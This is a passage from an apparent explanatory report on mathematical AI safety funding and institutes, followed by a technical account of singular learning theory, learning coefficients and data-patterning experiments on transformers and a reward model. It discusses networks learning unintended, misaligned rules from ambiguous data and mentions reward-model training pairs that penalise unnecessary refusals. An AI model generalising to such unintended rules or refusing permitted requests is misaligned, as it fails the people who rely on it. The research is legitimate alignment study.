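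In September Tsimerman announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million. MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, starting in January 2027, to learn from researchers and engineers who develop the most advanced models. It will run seminars and working groups, and teach the participants existing theories before they try to invent new ones. When peer review would take too long, they will publish in lecture notes or blogs instead. This should speed up the exchange of ideas, but it also removes a check when newcomers are most likely to rediscover known results under different names.

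Tsimerman appears to be working for OpenAI while serving as MAISI's scientific director. Hemmadi, reporting on MAISI's launch, describes him as on leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI, and presents the institute as a bridge between mathematics and AI development. Rieger (2026) reported in July, in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, that he was leaving the university, but the podcast TOE also describes his departure from academia as temporary. According to Be Giant, MAISI is not affiliated with any company, so it is formally independent of OpenAI, although its scientific director apparently is not. None of these accounts explains how he will divide his time, or what he would do if MAISI's researchers wanted to publish something that embarrassed OpenAI.

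### Working inside or outside an AI company

Rieger reports that Tsimerman considers a machine-learning laboratory the best place for him to work on safety. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside, but they list several advantages of joining a company: employees can use models that outsiders cannot, see what the company is training, and work behind security that a small organisation would struggle to pay for. Outsiders may find access even harder to get if companies wait longer before releasing their best models. Resolution hopes that good security will persuade companies to share, but concedes that a company may not always be free to decide who gets access.

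The first reason they give for independence is "We might need to yell". If they find only evidence that alignment is hard, they think it will be easier to say so loudly from outside. In *Import AI 461*, Clark welcomed Resolution's launch partly because an independent group could raise the alarm about the leading AI companies. He co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies, so he has no obvious interest in exaggerating the point.

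Resolution's second reason is that its founders think safety research at the companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches. A theorist promised freedom might still end up doing whatever is urgent for the next model. This objection seems particularly relevant to Tsimerman, who presumably has more to offer as a mathematician than as an engineer. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine-learning professor quoted by Rieger, compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

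Employees can speak out too. A few days after announcing his move, Tsimerman publicly welcomed an open letter in which AI company staff called for US infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development. But supporting a general policy is easier for employees than reporting that their own employer has built something unsafe, and he has had little time to show whether he could do that.

Other mathematicians were more worried about the companies' influence on their profession. Coda Story quotes Joshua Grochow of the University of Colorado Boulder, who thinks companies present success in mathematics as evidence that their AI can solve everything. Hiring a Fields medallist may add to that impression, whatever he works on. Some mathematicians also fear that talented young people will refine proprietary algorithms instead of doing research. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling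 with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman says of his sudden publicity, "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can". MAISI is a practical way to do that, and people can take part without joining a company.

### Dependence on one funder

Resolution and MAISI differ in their ties to AI companies, but both depend on Coefficient Giving, which is initially Resolution's only funder. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, with a $36 million grant. A dominant funder can act quickly, but if it misjudges a theory, the mistake affects much of the field.

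A funder's judgement of technical research can depend on very few people. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its technical research. The following year it promised MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because one respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably.

Resolution hopes to find more funders and expects new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock-market listing. Stan estimates that $40 billion a year depends on two such listings. The new money would make the field depend less on Coefficient Giving and more on how well AI companies do. Donors whose wealth is in those companies' shares might hesitate to support researchers who conclude that the companies should stop. Public money carries less of this risk, though OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment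 Project's £27 million.

### Incentives to relabel, and a shortage of people

Larger budgets also give mathematicians a reason to describe their existing research as alignment. UK AISI judged applications partly on relevance, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, the explanation of how a project would lead to safer AI. That help could turn a loose connection to alignment into a real plan, or it could just improve the wording. One of ARIA's small projects is about verifying constraint programming, in which software searches for solutions that satisfy a list of conditions. Verifying such software better may well be useful, but the project's researchers would still need to show which alignment problem it helps with.

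Iliad's selection method carries a similar risk. A strong mathematician who is new to alignment may not notice that a theorem restates something machine-learning researchers already know. But Iliad's courses are meant to teach the field, and mathematicians can probably learn about alignment more easily than people who know about alignment can learn advanced mathematics.

Funders could reduce the incentive to relabel by making some later payments depend on results, such as a prediction that beats the simplest alternative. The condition on Resolution's $52 million concerns hiring and computing instead. This is understandable, since basic research seldom keeps to a schedule, but it lets Resolution grow without showing that its theories work. The founders have at least said they want to publish obstacles as well as successes, which should make it easier for their researchers to admit that an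 approach has failed.

The hiring condition may also worsen a shortage that Resolution acknowledges. Experienced researchers who could help lead new organisations are scarce, and Resolution expects to compete for them with other alignment groups. Its founders came from two of the field's main institutions, including the team that ran the Alignment Project. Murfet organised the Sydney focus period, directed research at Timaeus and then co-founded Resolution. When a few people fill many roles, they can work together easily, but informed reviewers with no stake in the result are harder to find.

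Younger researchers may have the most difficulty moving into alignment. Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, though it has asked for ideas on how to support them, such as postdoc-style positions. Harvard CMSA, by contrast, urged universities and funders to prioritise students and early-career mathematicians. Iliad and Principles of Intelligence offer some of them a route into the field. MAISI could add senior researchers to it if some of its visiting professors keep working on alignment after returning to their universities.

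## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed singular learning theory over two decades as a branch of Bayesian statistics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped to start Timaeus, asked Daniel Murfet what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet saw no use for it at first, but he told the podcast host Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he changed his mind after reading more about alignment. The theory gives a formula for which of several solutions the posterior favours, but its link to gradient descent is still unproved.

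### Why neural networks are singular

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and a small move in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. The Fisher information matrix measures those rates. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Fitting a straight line to scattered points is a regular problem, because any change in the slope or height gives a different line. Neural networks are singular, because some changes to their parameters leave the function they compute unchanged. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights and bias that feed into such a unit and halving the weights leading out of it gives the same function.

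Murfet finds this kind of freedom rather dull because it exists almost everywhere in parameter space. He is more interested in freedom that varies between solutions. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A solution that leaves many units unused therefore has more freedom than one that uses them all, even though both have the same number of parameters.

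In a regular model, the posterior narrows to a bell-shaped peak around the single best parameter setting as data accumulate. In a singular model, the best settings can form a curve or several intersecting surfaces, and the classical theorem describing this peak no longer applies.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory measures the freedom around the best settings by volume. Choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and find the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of all the settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The loss here is the average over the whole source of data, not over a finite training set. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume follows the law

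$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, is a smaller correction, and $c$ is a constant. Some tiny models show how the exponent behaves:

| Loss | Settings with loss below $\epsilon$ | Volume grows as | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
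| $(u+v)^2$ | a strip along the line $u=-v$ | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $u^2v^2$ | a cross around both axes | $\epsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\epsilon)$ | 1/2 |

In the top row the data determine both parameters. The loss $(u+v)^2$ arises when two units do the same job, so the data constrain the sum of $u$ and $v$ but not their difference. The loss $w^4$ is lowest only at $w = 0$, but it is so flat nearby that many settings are almost as good. If the tolerance becomes 10,000 times smaller, the disc shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the strip by 100 and the interval by only 10.

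When the loss is a sum of squares, $\lambda$ is half the number of squares. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. A model with ten parameters whose loss involves only eight squares has a coefficient of 4 instead of 5, and flatter directions can lower it further. The coefficient is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting whose error is half as large.

A large network has many solutions with different amounts of freedom, so researchers need a value for each one. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) by the same law, but counts only the settings in a small ball around a particular minimum $w^*$. Machine-learning researchers had long measured the flatness of minima by the second derivatives of the loss. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU unit can change those measures even though the network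 still computes the same function. The LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, including this rescaling.

### The trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

Since the posterior weight after $n$ samples is proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-nL(w)}$, a setting whose loss is $10/n$ above the local minimum has only $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%, of the best setting's weight relative to its prior. Most of the remaining weight therefore belongs to settings within roughly $1/n$ of the minimum, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The total weight around a solution is then roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

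$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The posterior favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The term $nL$ penalises inaccuracy, and $\lambda \log n$ penalises solutions that only a small volume of parameter settings can implement. In a regular model, $\lambda$ equals $d/2$ and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models.

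Suppose that solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B, but a coefficient 10 lower. The posterior favours A as long as

$$0.001\,n < 10 \log n$$

A and B have equal weight at about 117,000 samples. At 110,000, A has over 400 times the weight of B, but by 125,000, B has about 2,000 times the weight of A. More data of the same kind can move the posterior abruptly to a different solution, which researchers call a Bayesian phase transition.

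The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on how much prior weight each solution started with. If B had started with a thousand times as much prior weight as A, the switch would have come at about 109,000 samples. If the coefficients had also differed by only 1, B would have stayed ahead throughout. Murfet says the constant was not negligible at the sample sizes in one set of his group's experiments on a small network. The formula is therefore most reliable when the coefficients differ a lot or the dataset is very large.

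When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the posterior odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient grow as $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the difference between their coefficients. With a difference of 1 and a million samples, the odds are about a million to one, ignoring the prior.

Watanabe also proved that $\lambda$ governs generalisation. When a Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by the posterior, its expected error on fresh data exceeds the unavoidable minimum by about $\lambda/n$. The classical theory gives $d/2n$, which would greatly overestimate this excess for a large network. But Watanabe's result holds for fresh data from the same source, whereas alignment researchers worry most about data from a different one. It also requires technical conditions that Lau and colleagues could guarantee when they generated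 the data from a known model. They say it is unclear whether the conditions hold for real data.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ exactly by resolving the singularities of the loss, but this is so difficult that they have done it for only a few kinds of model. No one has an exact method for a language model. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derived upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. The bounds match the known values when the network has one input, but can exceed the true value when it has more.

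Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start from the trained parameters $w^*$ and let the weights wander nearby, visiting each setting $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the training data, $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

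$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

The small models show why this works. In a direction where the loss rises as the square of the distance from the minimum, the sampled points have an average excess loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, however steeply it rises. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, that direction's correct contribution to the LLC. If the loss rises as the fourth power, the result is 1/4. The usual theoretical choice is $\beta = 1/\log n$, so with a million training examples $n\beta$ is about 72,000. An average rise in loss of 0.001 would then mean an LLC of about 72.

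To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with added noise. At each step the software computes the gradient on a small random batch of data and changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{s}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\right) + \text{noise}$$

The noise is Gaussian, with variance $s$ for each weight. A step takes about as much compute as a training step, so the method is practical for large networks.

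The user has to choose $\beta$, $\gamma$, the step size $s$, the batch size, the number of steps, and how many early samples to discard. If $\gamma$ is too large, the pull keeps the weights from exploring and makes the estimate too low. If $\gamma$ is too small, the weights may drift to another solution. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that researchers often use other values of $\beta$ because the sampler behaves better. Watanabe proved a theorem that allows this if $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$, but it assumes a strictly bounded neighbourhood instead of the Gaussian pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull gives the right answer under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but left the proof for later.

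The best test so far uses deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together with no nonlinear function in between. Miki Aoyagi had worked out their exact coefficients, and Lau and colleagues found that the estimates matched them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. This surprised Murfet, who had been pessimistic about estimating the coefficient at that scale.

SGLD's performance on deep linear networks is hard to explain theoretically. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees assume the gradient does not grow too quickly away from a minimum. Deep linear networks violate this assumption, and related samplers can diverge when it fails. The paper compares five samplers on networks with known coefficients. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter captured the local geometry best.

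Real networks have nonlinear units and, in Murfet's view, more complicated kinds of freedom. He told Filan in 2024 that researchers had "basically no idea" whether the estimates were accurate for language models. He trusted changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute value. This would be a serious limitation for the worked example above, because finding the crossover requires the actual difference between two coefficients.

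### The argument for alignment

Developers mostly align models by shaping what they learn from, for example fine-tuning them on chosen examples or rewarding answers that people prefer. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this controls behaviour only indirectly, because the data influence which internal structures form, and those structures determine what the model does in new situations. When several structures fit the data equally well, as in the coin game, singular learning theory might predict which one a network will learn. Developers could then in principle foresee a bad outcome and change the data to prevent it.

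The earlier calculation for that game gave "move right" and "go to the coin" fixed shares of prior weight, so more levels could not change the odds. In a real network, the settings that fit perfectly usually have no volume, so the odds depend on the volume of nearly perfect fits around them. If "move right" has a coefficient lower by 1/2, the odds in favour of this unintended rule grow as the square root of $n$, so a hundred times more levels of the same sort multiply them by ten.

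Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider a case where the data do distinguish the intended behaviour from a simpler, misaligned one. The intended behaviour has a lower loss, like solution B, but the posterior favours the misaligned one until there are enough samples. With too little data, a developer could therefore get the misaligned behaviour even after specifying the intended one exactly.

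Murfet connects this to a worry that a model's capabilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Arithmetic explains many patterns in the world, so a network may learn it in a way that survives a large change in the data. Behaviour that developers add in later training may be more fragile. He hopes the theory will eventually help measure which structures are robust, though he said this account did not yet have much support.

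A low coefficient does not mean that a solution is safe, or even simple in the everyday sense. Joar Skalse, a critic of the theory, objected that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low coefficient. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example with a single parameter $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be a simple function that returns its input, and $f_2$ a huge table of random values. The coefficient is 1/2 when $f_1$ is the correct answer and only 1/16 when $f_2$ is, because $w^8$ is very flat near zero. The random table therefore counts as the simpler function in this model. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly, but they have not shown this.

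To apply the theory, a researcher therefore has to find the coefficient of each candidate solution and cannot rely on intuition about which one is simpler. The researcher also has to know the candidates in advance, because someone who has never thought of "move right" will not compare its coefficient with that of the intended rule.

### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

These predictions all concern the posterior, but developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or its variants, which estimate the gradient from a small random batch at each step. Wang and Murfet (2026) write in *Patterning*, a paper on choosing training data to produce a desired solution, that the match between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". The hypothesis also has to relate training steps to numbers of samples, because the theory describes how the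 posterior changes with the number of samples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that a network at a given step resembles the posterior for some number of samples, and that this number grows as training continues.

There are mathematical reasons to expect SGD to somewhat resemble SGLD, since the random choice of batches adds noise to SGD, much as SGLD adds it deliberately. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD with small steps and small batches approximately samples from a version of the posterior in which the learning rate and batch size set the strength of the noise. The argument assumes that the pattern of the noise changes slowly across parameter space. This assumption may be poor near singularities, where the geometry can change sharply.

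Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how noise moves a network among zero-loss solutions once it has reached one. For example, the loss $x^4y^2$ is zero on both axes. Near the $x$-axis it rises as $y^2$, so the LLC there is 1/2, and near the $y$-axis it rises as $x^4$, so the LLC there is 1/4. A network that starts on the $x$-axis sits in a valley that widens towards the origin, and random moves tend to carry it towards the wider part. Larsson's calculation suggests that it reaches the $y$-axis, where the LLC is lower, and stays there.

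For a large class of smooth losses, Larsson derived a candidate description of this motion, in which the network drifts towards solutions with lower coefficients. This is probably the most direct theoretical support for the hypothesis, but he did not prove that the actual process converges to it. He assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary SGD, and his theorem does not cover ReLU units. The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's coefficient is defined by the loss over the whole data distribution.

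Experimental evidence is mixed on whether SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. Murfet reports that in one small network, SGD seemed to find the solutions that the posterior favoured. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) trained many identical small networks on a simple classification task and compared the solutions with samples from SGLD, which approximate the posterior. SGD tended to find solutions with low coefficients, but it favoured one group of solutions more than the approximate posterior did. After they corrected for how easily SGD could reach different regions, the two distributions almost matched. However, they chose a setting in the correction by checking how well their theory fitted the SGD results, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction would be. They also say that the theory is incomplete for adaptive optimisers such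 as Adam, which developers commonly use to train language models.

Other results suggest that training does not always resemble the posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares gradient descent without noise, run for a very long time, with the posterior as its noise shrinks to zero. The two can end up in different places, because a network trained without noise can stay stuck in one region forever, while the posterior always gives some weight to the others. Researchers use SGLD to sample the posterior, but even SGLD has no general guarantee of doing so across a whole neural network, so it would be surprising if ordinary training did so more accurately.

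Deep linear networks that start with very small weights tend to learn in stages, from simple approximations to more complex ones, but they can learn quite differently when the starting weights are larger. In the free-energy formula, the starting distribution affects only the constant term, which becomes unimportant with enough data. Murfet speculates that this term could still account for the difference at realistic sample sizes.

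As Levine notes, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum. Deep linear networks, however, spend the long pauses between stages near saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but still falls in some directions. The estimator returns a number at a saddle, but mathematicians have not settled what that number should measure. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen under SGD.

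The hypothesis is most plausible for solutions that lie close together. Murfet suggests that partway through training, a network may be able to develop either a simple improvement or a more complex one that lowers the loss further, and that its local geometry could then indicate which will develop. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and comparing their coefficients may reveal little.

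Murfet expects the missing proof to seem less important if experiments keep finding that the LLC tracks real changes inside networks. The estimator measures how much the loss rises when someone perturbs the weights, which is informative whether or not training resembles Bayesian sampling. This is a good argument for using the LLC as a measurement, but a developer who wants to know whether training will produce "move right" or "go to the coin" needs a prediction about gradient descent. That prediction requires the link between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior to hold at least approximately.

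## What experiments with singular learning theory have shown

The first experiments on transformers only measured the local learning coefficient, to see whether it changes when a network learns something new. Later ones used the theory to choose training data, at first for toy models and then, in 2026, for a model with nine billion parameters. Most of this work comes from people at Timaeus and Resolution, who have a stake in the theory. An outside test by three researchers in Los Angeles, published in November 2026, had more mixed results.

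### The coefficient during training

A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and some learn to continue repeated phrases. After "A B C A B", for example, a trained model predicts C. An early head records which token came just before each position. A later one, the induction head, uses this record to find the position after the earlier B and copies the token there. Together these heads form the induction circuit.

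Models form induction heads quite suddenly, but the change is easy to miss in the overall loss curve. In models that Barez and colleagues describe, the heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the curve showed only a small bump.

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for such changes with the LLC. They trained a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and estimated the LLC at many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Changes in the estimates coincided with identifiable developments inside the network, including the formation of the induction circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, however, the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers matched changes in the estimates to known events after training had finished, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

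A rival line of work has done better at prediction. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. One group explained this as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. They used this explanation to predict two new effects, one of which was that a network could lose its ability to generalise, and then observed both.

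*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* comes closer to making a prediction in advance. It extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best achievable. The proof needs a condition that holds, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. If ordinary training resembles the posterior, an agent should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and its LLC should rise at each step.

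The experiment used a simulated mouse that had to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one version, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers, first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. The grid has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC estimate rose.

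The middle policy is much like "move right" in the coin game, since the agent goes where the cheese often is rather than where it sees it. A theory about simplicity and accuracy gives the right order for these policies, which is encouraging. But the prediction was only qualitative, and other measures of complexity would presumably have risen too. The LLC estimate also drifted downwards in the final phase of every run, although the policy hardly changed, so a change in the estimate doesn't always mean a change in behaviour.

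### Susceptibilities

An LLC curve for a whole network can suggest that something has changed, but not which part is responsible. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by borrowing the concept of susceptibility from physics. A material's magnetic susceptibility measures how much it magnetises in a weak external field. In their version, the posterior around a trained network replaces the material, and a small change in the training data replaces the field.

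Let $\phi(w)$ be any measurable property of a network with parameters $w$, and $\langle\phi\rangle$ its average over the posterior. Suppose that a fraction $h$ of the training data now comes from a new source. Write $\Delta L(w)$ for the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The change multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, up to rescaling, so the average shifts towards settings that do well on the new data. For small $h$ the shift is proportional to a covariance:

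$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

For example, suppose the posterior contains just two settings with equal weight. In the first, the property $\phi$ is 0 and $\Delta L$ is 0. In the second, $\phi$ is 2 and $\Delta L$ is 0.1. The covariance is 0.05, so $\chi = -0.05$. Adding the new data lowers the average of $\phi$, because the setting with the higher value handles that data worse. The formula is useful because researchers can estimate the effect of many different changes in the data from samples around one trained network, without retraining it each time.

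Baker and colleagues applied this to the same kind of 3-million-parameter transformer, which has 16 attention heads. For each head, $\phi$ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights varied. They calculated each head's susceptibility to individual tokens, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets. After they subtracted each head's average, a negative value suggested that the head helped to predict the token, and a positive value suggested that it made the prediction worse.

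They then used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The largest pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads shared it, and it seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in four independently trained models. A third pattern gave positive values to five heads, three of which earlier work had linked to closing brackets.

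The pattern that picked out the induction circuit explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it appeared in all four models, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Researchers already knew about these groups of heads, though, and had found the bracket heads by ablation (switching off a component and seeing what changes). The susceptibilities correlated very little with the effects of ablation, so they measure something different, but the experiment did not show that they reveal structure that simpler methods miss.

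### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation of how a change in the data would affect the network. In a method they call patterning, they chose an effect and calculated which change in the data should produce it.

Put the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with one row for each property and one column for each kind of data. For small changes, and leaving out a constant, the effect on the properties is

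$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

There are usually far more kinds of data than properties, so many different changes $dh$ would give the desired $d\mu$. Wang and Murfet take the smallest one, measured by the sum of squares. It contains nothing that leaves all the properties unchanged, since that part would only make it larger. It must therefore be a combination of the rows of $\chi$, which we can write as $dh = \chi^{T}a$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $\chi\chi^{T}a = d\mu$, and so, if the rows are independent,

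$$dh = \chi^{T}(\chi\chi^{T})^{-1}\,d\mu$$

If a property has a susceptibility of 3 to one kind of data and 1 to another, the smallest change in the data that raises the property by 1 is 0.3 of the first kind and 0.1 of the second. The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes, so researchers have to test whether it works for changes large enough to be useful.

Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer. They scored every training token using the pattern Baker and colleagues had found, then multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely tied to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models at each setting. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. A multiplier of 4 made them form earlier and often produced three of them, where ordinary training typically produced one. Removing the induction tokens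 also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

The result agrees with the theory, but it isn't very surprising that a model fails to learn about repeated phrases when they no longer count in training. Weighting those phrases with a simple hand-written rule might have worked as well, but none of the four settings includes that comparison.

In a second experiment, small transformers had to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The Nested rule checks the nesting, while the Equal-Count rule only checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. As in the coin game, perfect training accuracy did not show which rule a model had learned. The training set left out strings such as "))((", on which the rules disagree, so researchers could use those strings to find out.

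According to the formula, lowering the LLC of the Nested solution and raising that of the Equal-Count solution should favour Nested. Under some simplifying assumptions, each string's weight should change in proportion to the difference between its susceptibilities at the two solutions. Wang and Murfet measured these susceptibilities in 30 trained models. The strings with the largest differences fell into two recognisable types, and they generated more of each. Both rules classify every added string the same way, so the new data did not directly show which rule to learn.

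They then trained 100 models on each dataset and measured each model's accuracy on the strings left out of training. A score near 1 means the model learned Nested, and a score near 0 means it learned Equal-Count. Models trained on the original data averaged 0.310. Adding one type of string lowered the average to 0.004, with every model learning Equal-Count. Adding the other type raised it to 0.497.

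This is probably the best evidence that the theory can help to control generalisation, though it has some weaknesses. The effect was much stronger in favour of the cruder rule than the correct one. Wang and Murfet also found that the LLCs had only partly moved as planned. The strings meant to favour Equal-Count raised the LLC of Nested solutions, as intended. The strings meant to favour Nested were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count solutions, but they lowered the LLC everywhere, and most of all for Nested. The balance still shifted towards Nested, but not for the reason the researchers expected. They also needed trained examples of both solutions to start with, and a developer worried about an unknown misaligned solution would not have an example of it.

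### Pythia and a reward model

Researchers have since applied these methods to much larger networks. Pythia is a family of open language models released with many checkpoints from training. Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated LLCs for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that they were closely related to how far the models could be compressed. That fits with the LLC being a measure of complexity, but it reveals little about what a model has learned. Another group used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to sort tokens into clusters by their susceptibilities. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse-coding methods had found in a 70-million-parameter model.

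The most practical experiment so far concerns a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers, each labeled with the one a person preferred, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. In open datasets the longer answer is the preferred one 56–63% of the time, and reward models trained on them amplify this into a strong bias toward length. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to remove this bias from a reward model based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

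They used the RM-Bench benchmark, in which each correct and incorrect answer comes in a short, a long and a formatted version. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer does in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. A model that scores answers only on content should do about equally well on all three. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each set, set a target of higher Easy loss and lower Hard loss, and retrained the model with the resulting weights on the pairs. For the 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the accuracy before and after patterning, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

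| Type of question | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Requests to refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Sensitive requests to answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

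Overall, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17, and total accuracy barely changed. The bias towards elaborate answers almost disappeared in chat but did not change in code. On sensitive requests that the chatbot should answer, the bias reversed, and the model became much worse at recognising a good answer when it was longer than the bad one.

Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. These pairs train a model to prefer a full answer to an unnecessary refusal, but they also look like examples of a preference for longer answers. A further experiment confirmed that the weights on these pairs largely accounted for the damage. A second target, which treated the types of question separately, gave a smaller gain of 10.2 points on Hard but raised overall accuracy by 1.7.

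Wang and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, weighting the pairs by length alone, and it did far worse. It pushed Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy and lowered the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by much more than the 1.4 points lost with patterning. The patterning weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and partly worked on a Llama model. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it, has raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points, though on different models.

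The evaluation was not fully independent of the method. The researchers took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The 14.2-point gain on Hard therefore shows how well they could fix a bias that a benchmark already measured. They also had to tune the strength of the intervention by trial and error, because the weights were too large for the formula to be reliable.

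### A test against a known circuit

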